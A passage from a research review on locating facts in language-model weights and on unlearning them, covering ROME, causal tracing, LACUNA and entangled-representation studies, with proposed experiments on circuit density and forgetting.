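*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) offers a reason for the mismatch. It shows that ROME's edits roughly amount to changing the model's internal state along a single direction. It argues that a suitable direction probably exists in every feed-forward layer between two components that pass the relevant information along, even if that layer isn't involved in recalling the fact. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact is stored.

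Better ways of locating facts may also be more useful. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that edits to facts about athletes did the least damage to a model's other abilities when the location was chosen by manual analysis of the model's mechanism. Edits located by causal tracing did more damage. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of one model, LLaDA, but the relationship depended on the model. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, since a correlation across layers does not show that tracing can predict which layer suits a particular fact.

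Two studies avoided having to find where a model stores a fact by choosing the location in advance. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two models invented facts by training only a random 10% of the vectors stored in their feed-forward layers. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and five seeds, changing the original vectors gave no clear advantage (every p-value was above 0.3).

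In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They stored the personal details of invented people in chosen weights of models with one and seven billion parameters. Existing unlearning methods targeted those weights barely better than chance, but a simple method given their true location removed the details well. After further training on other people's details, fewer of the removed email addresses came back with this method than with the existing ones. For phone and licence numbers, the best existing method was equally good at preventing their return.

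The methods in that comparison differed in more than location, while Lee and colleagues changed only the location. But they measured the balance between forgetting and retention and did not test whether removed facts returned after more training. Location may therefore matter little for stopping a model from giving an answer, but more for keeping that answer from returning with further training.

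### Changing a circuit's shape

To test whether density causes forgetting, a researcher has to change the shape of a circuit while keeping the facts and their strength the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* offers a template for such a test. It examines whether unlearning is harder when a model's knowledge of biology is mixed with its other knowledge. The researchers trained six models on Wikipedia and let biology articles change only a small reserved set of weights for part of the training. That part ranged from none of the training to all of it.

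Before applying unlearning, they checked that the training had worked by measuring how far biology had separated from other subjects inside each model. For the same loss of biology knowledge, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model under two unlearning methods, and about three-quarters as much under a third method. The researchers acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models.

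For circuits, the researcher could randomly divide invented concepts into two groups, making them equally difficult on average, and teach both to the same model. The researcher would let training on the first group change weights in only a few closely connected components, and let training on the second change the same number of weights spread across the model. The researcher would then extract the circuits to check that their densities differed. Both groups would go through the same later update.

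One group might still learn better than the other. To allow for this, the researcher could use 30 sentences per fact for half of each group and 90 for the other half, then compare the two shapes both at equal exposure and at equal scores after learning. This would be better than training the group that learns better for less time, which would even out the scores but give the groups different amounts of exposure. Repeating the experiment with several sets of components for each shape would help separate the effect of shape from that of location.

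If the group with denser circuits forgot more at equal scores, a likely cause would be density or something that changed with it. If the groups forgot equally, the original correlation more likely came from differences in strength or in the facts themselves. Either result might apply only to this artificial kind of training. Lee and colleagues give the same caution about their own experiment, since ordinary training can change all the weights.

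A simpler experiment could test the suggestion by Yao and colleagues that hubs make concepts vulnerable. The researcher would train two copies of a model on the biographies. In one, they would freeze the hubs' weights. In the other, they would freeze the same number of weights in components that matter as much for recall but have fewer connections. If damage to hubs causes the extra forgetting, the first copy should retain more, especially of the concepts with the most centralised circuits. Both copies would have to learn the biographies equally well, because a model that learns less usually forgets less.
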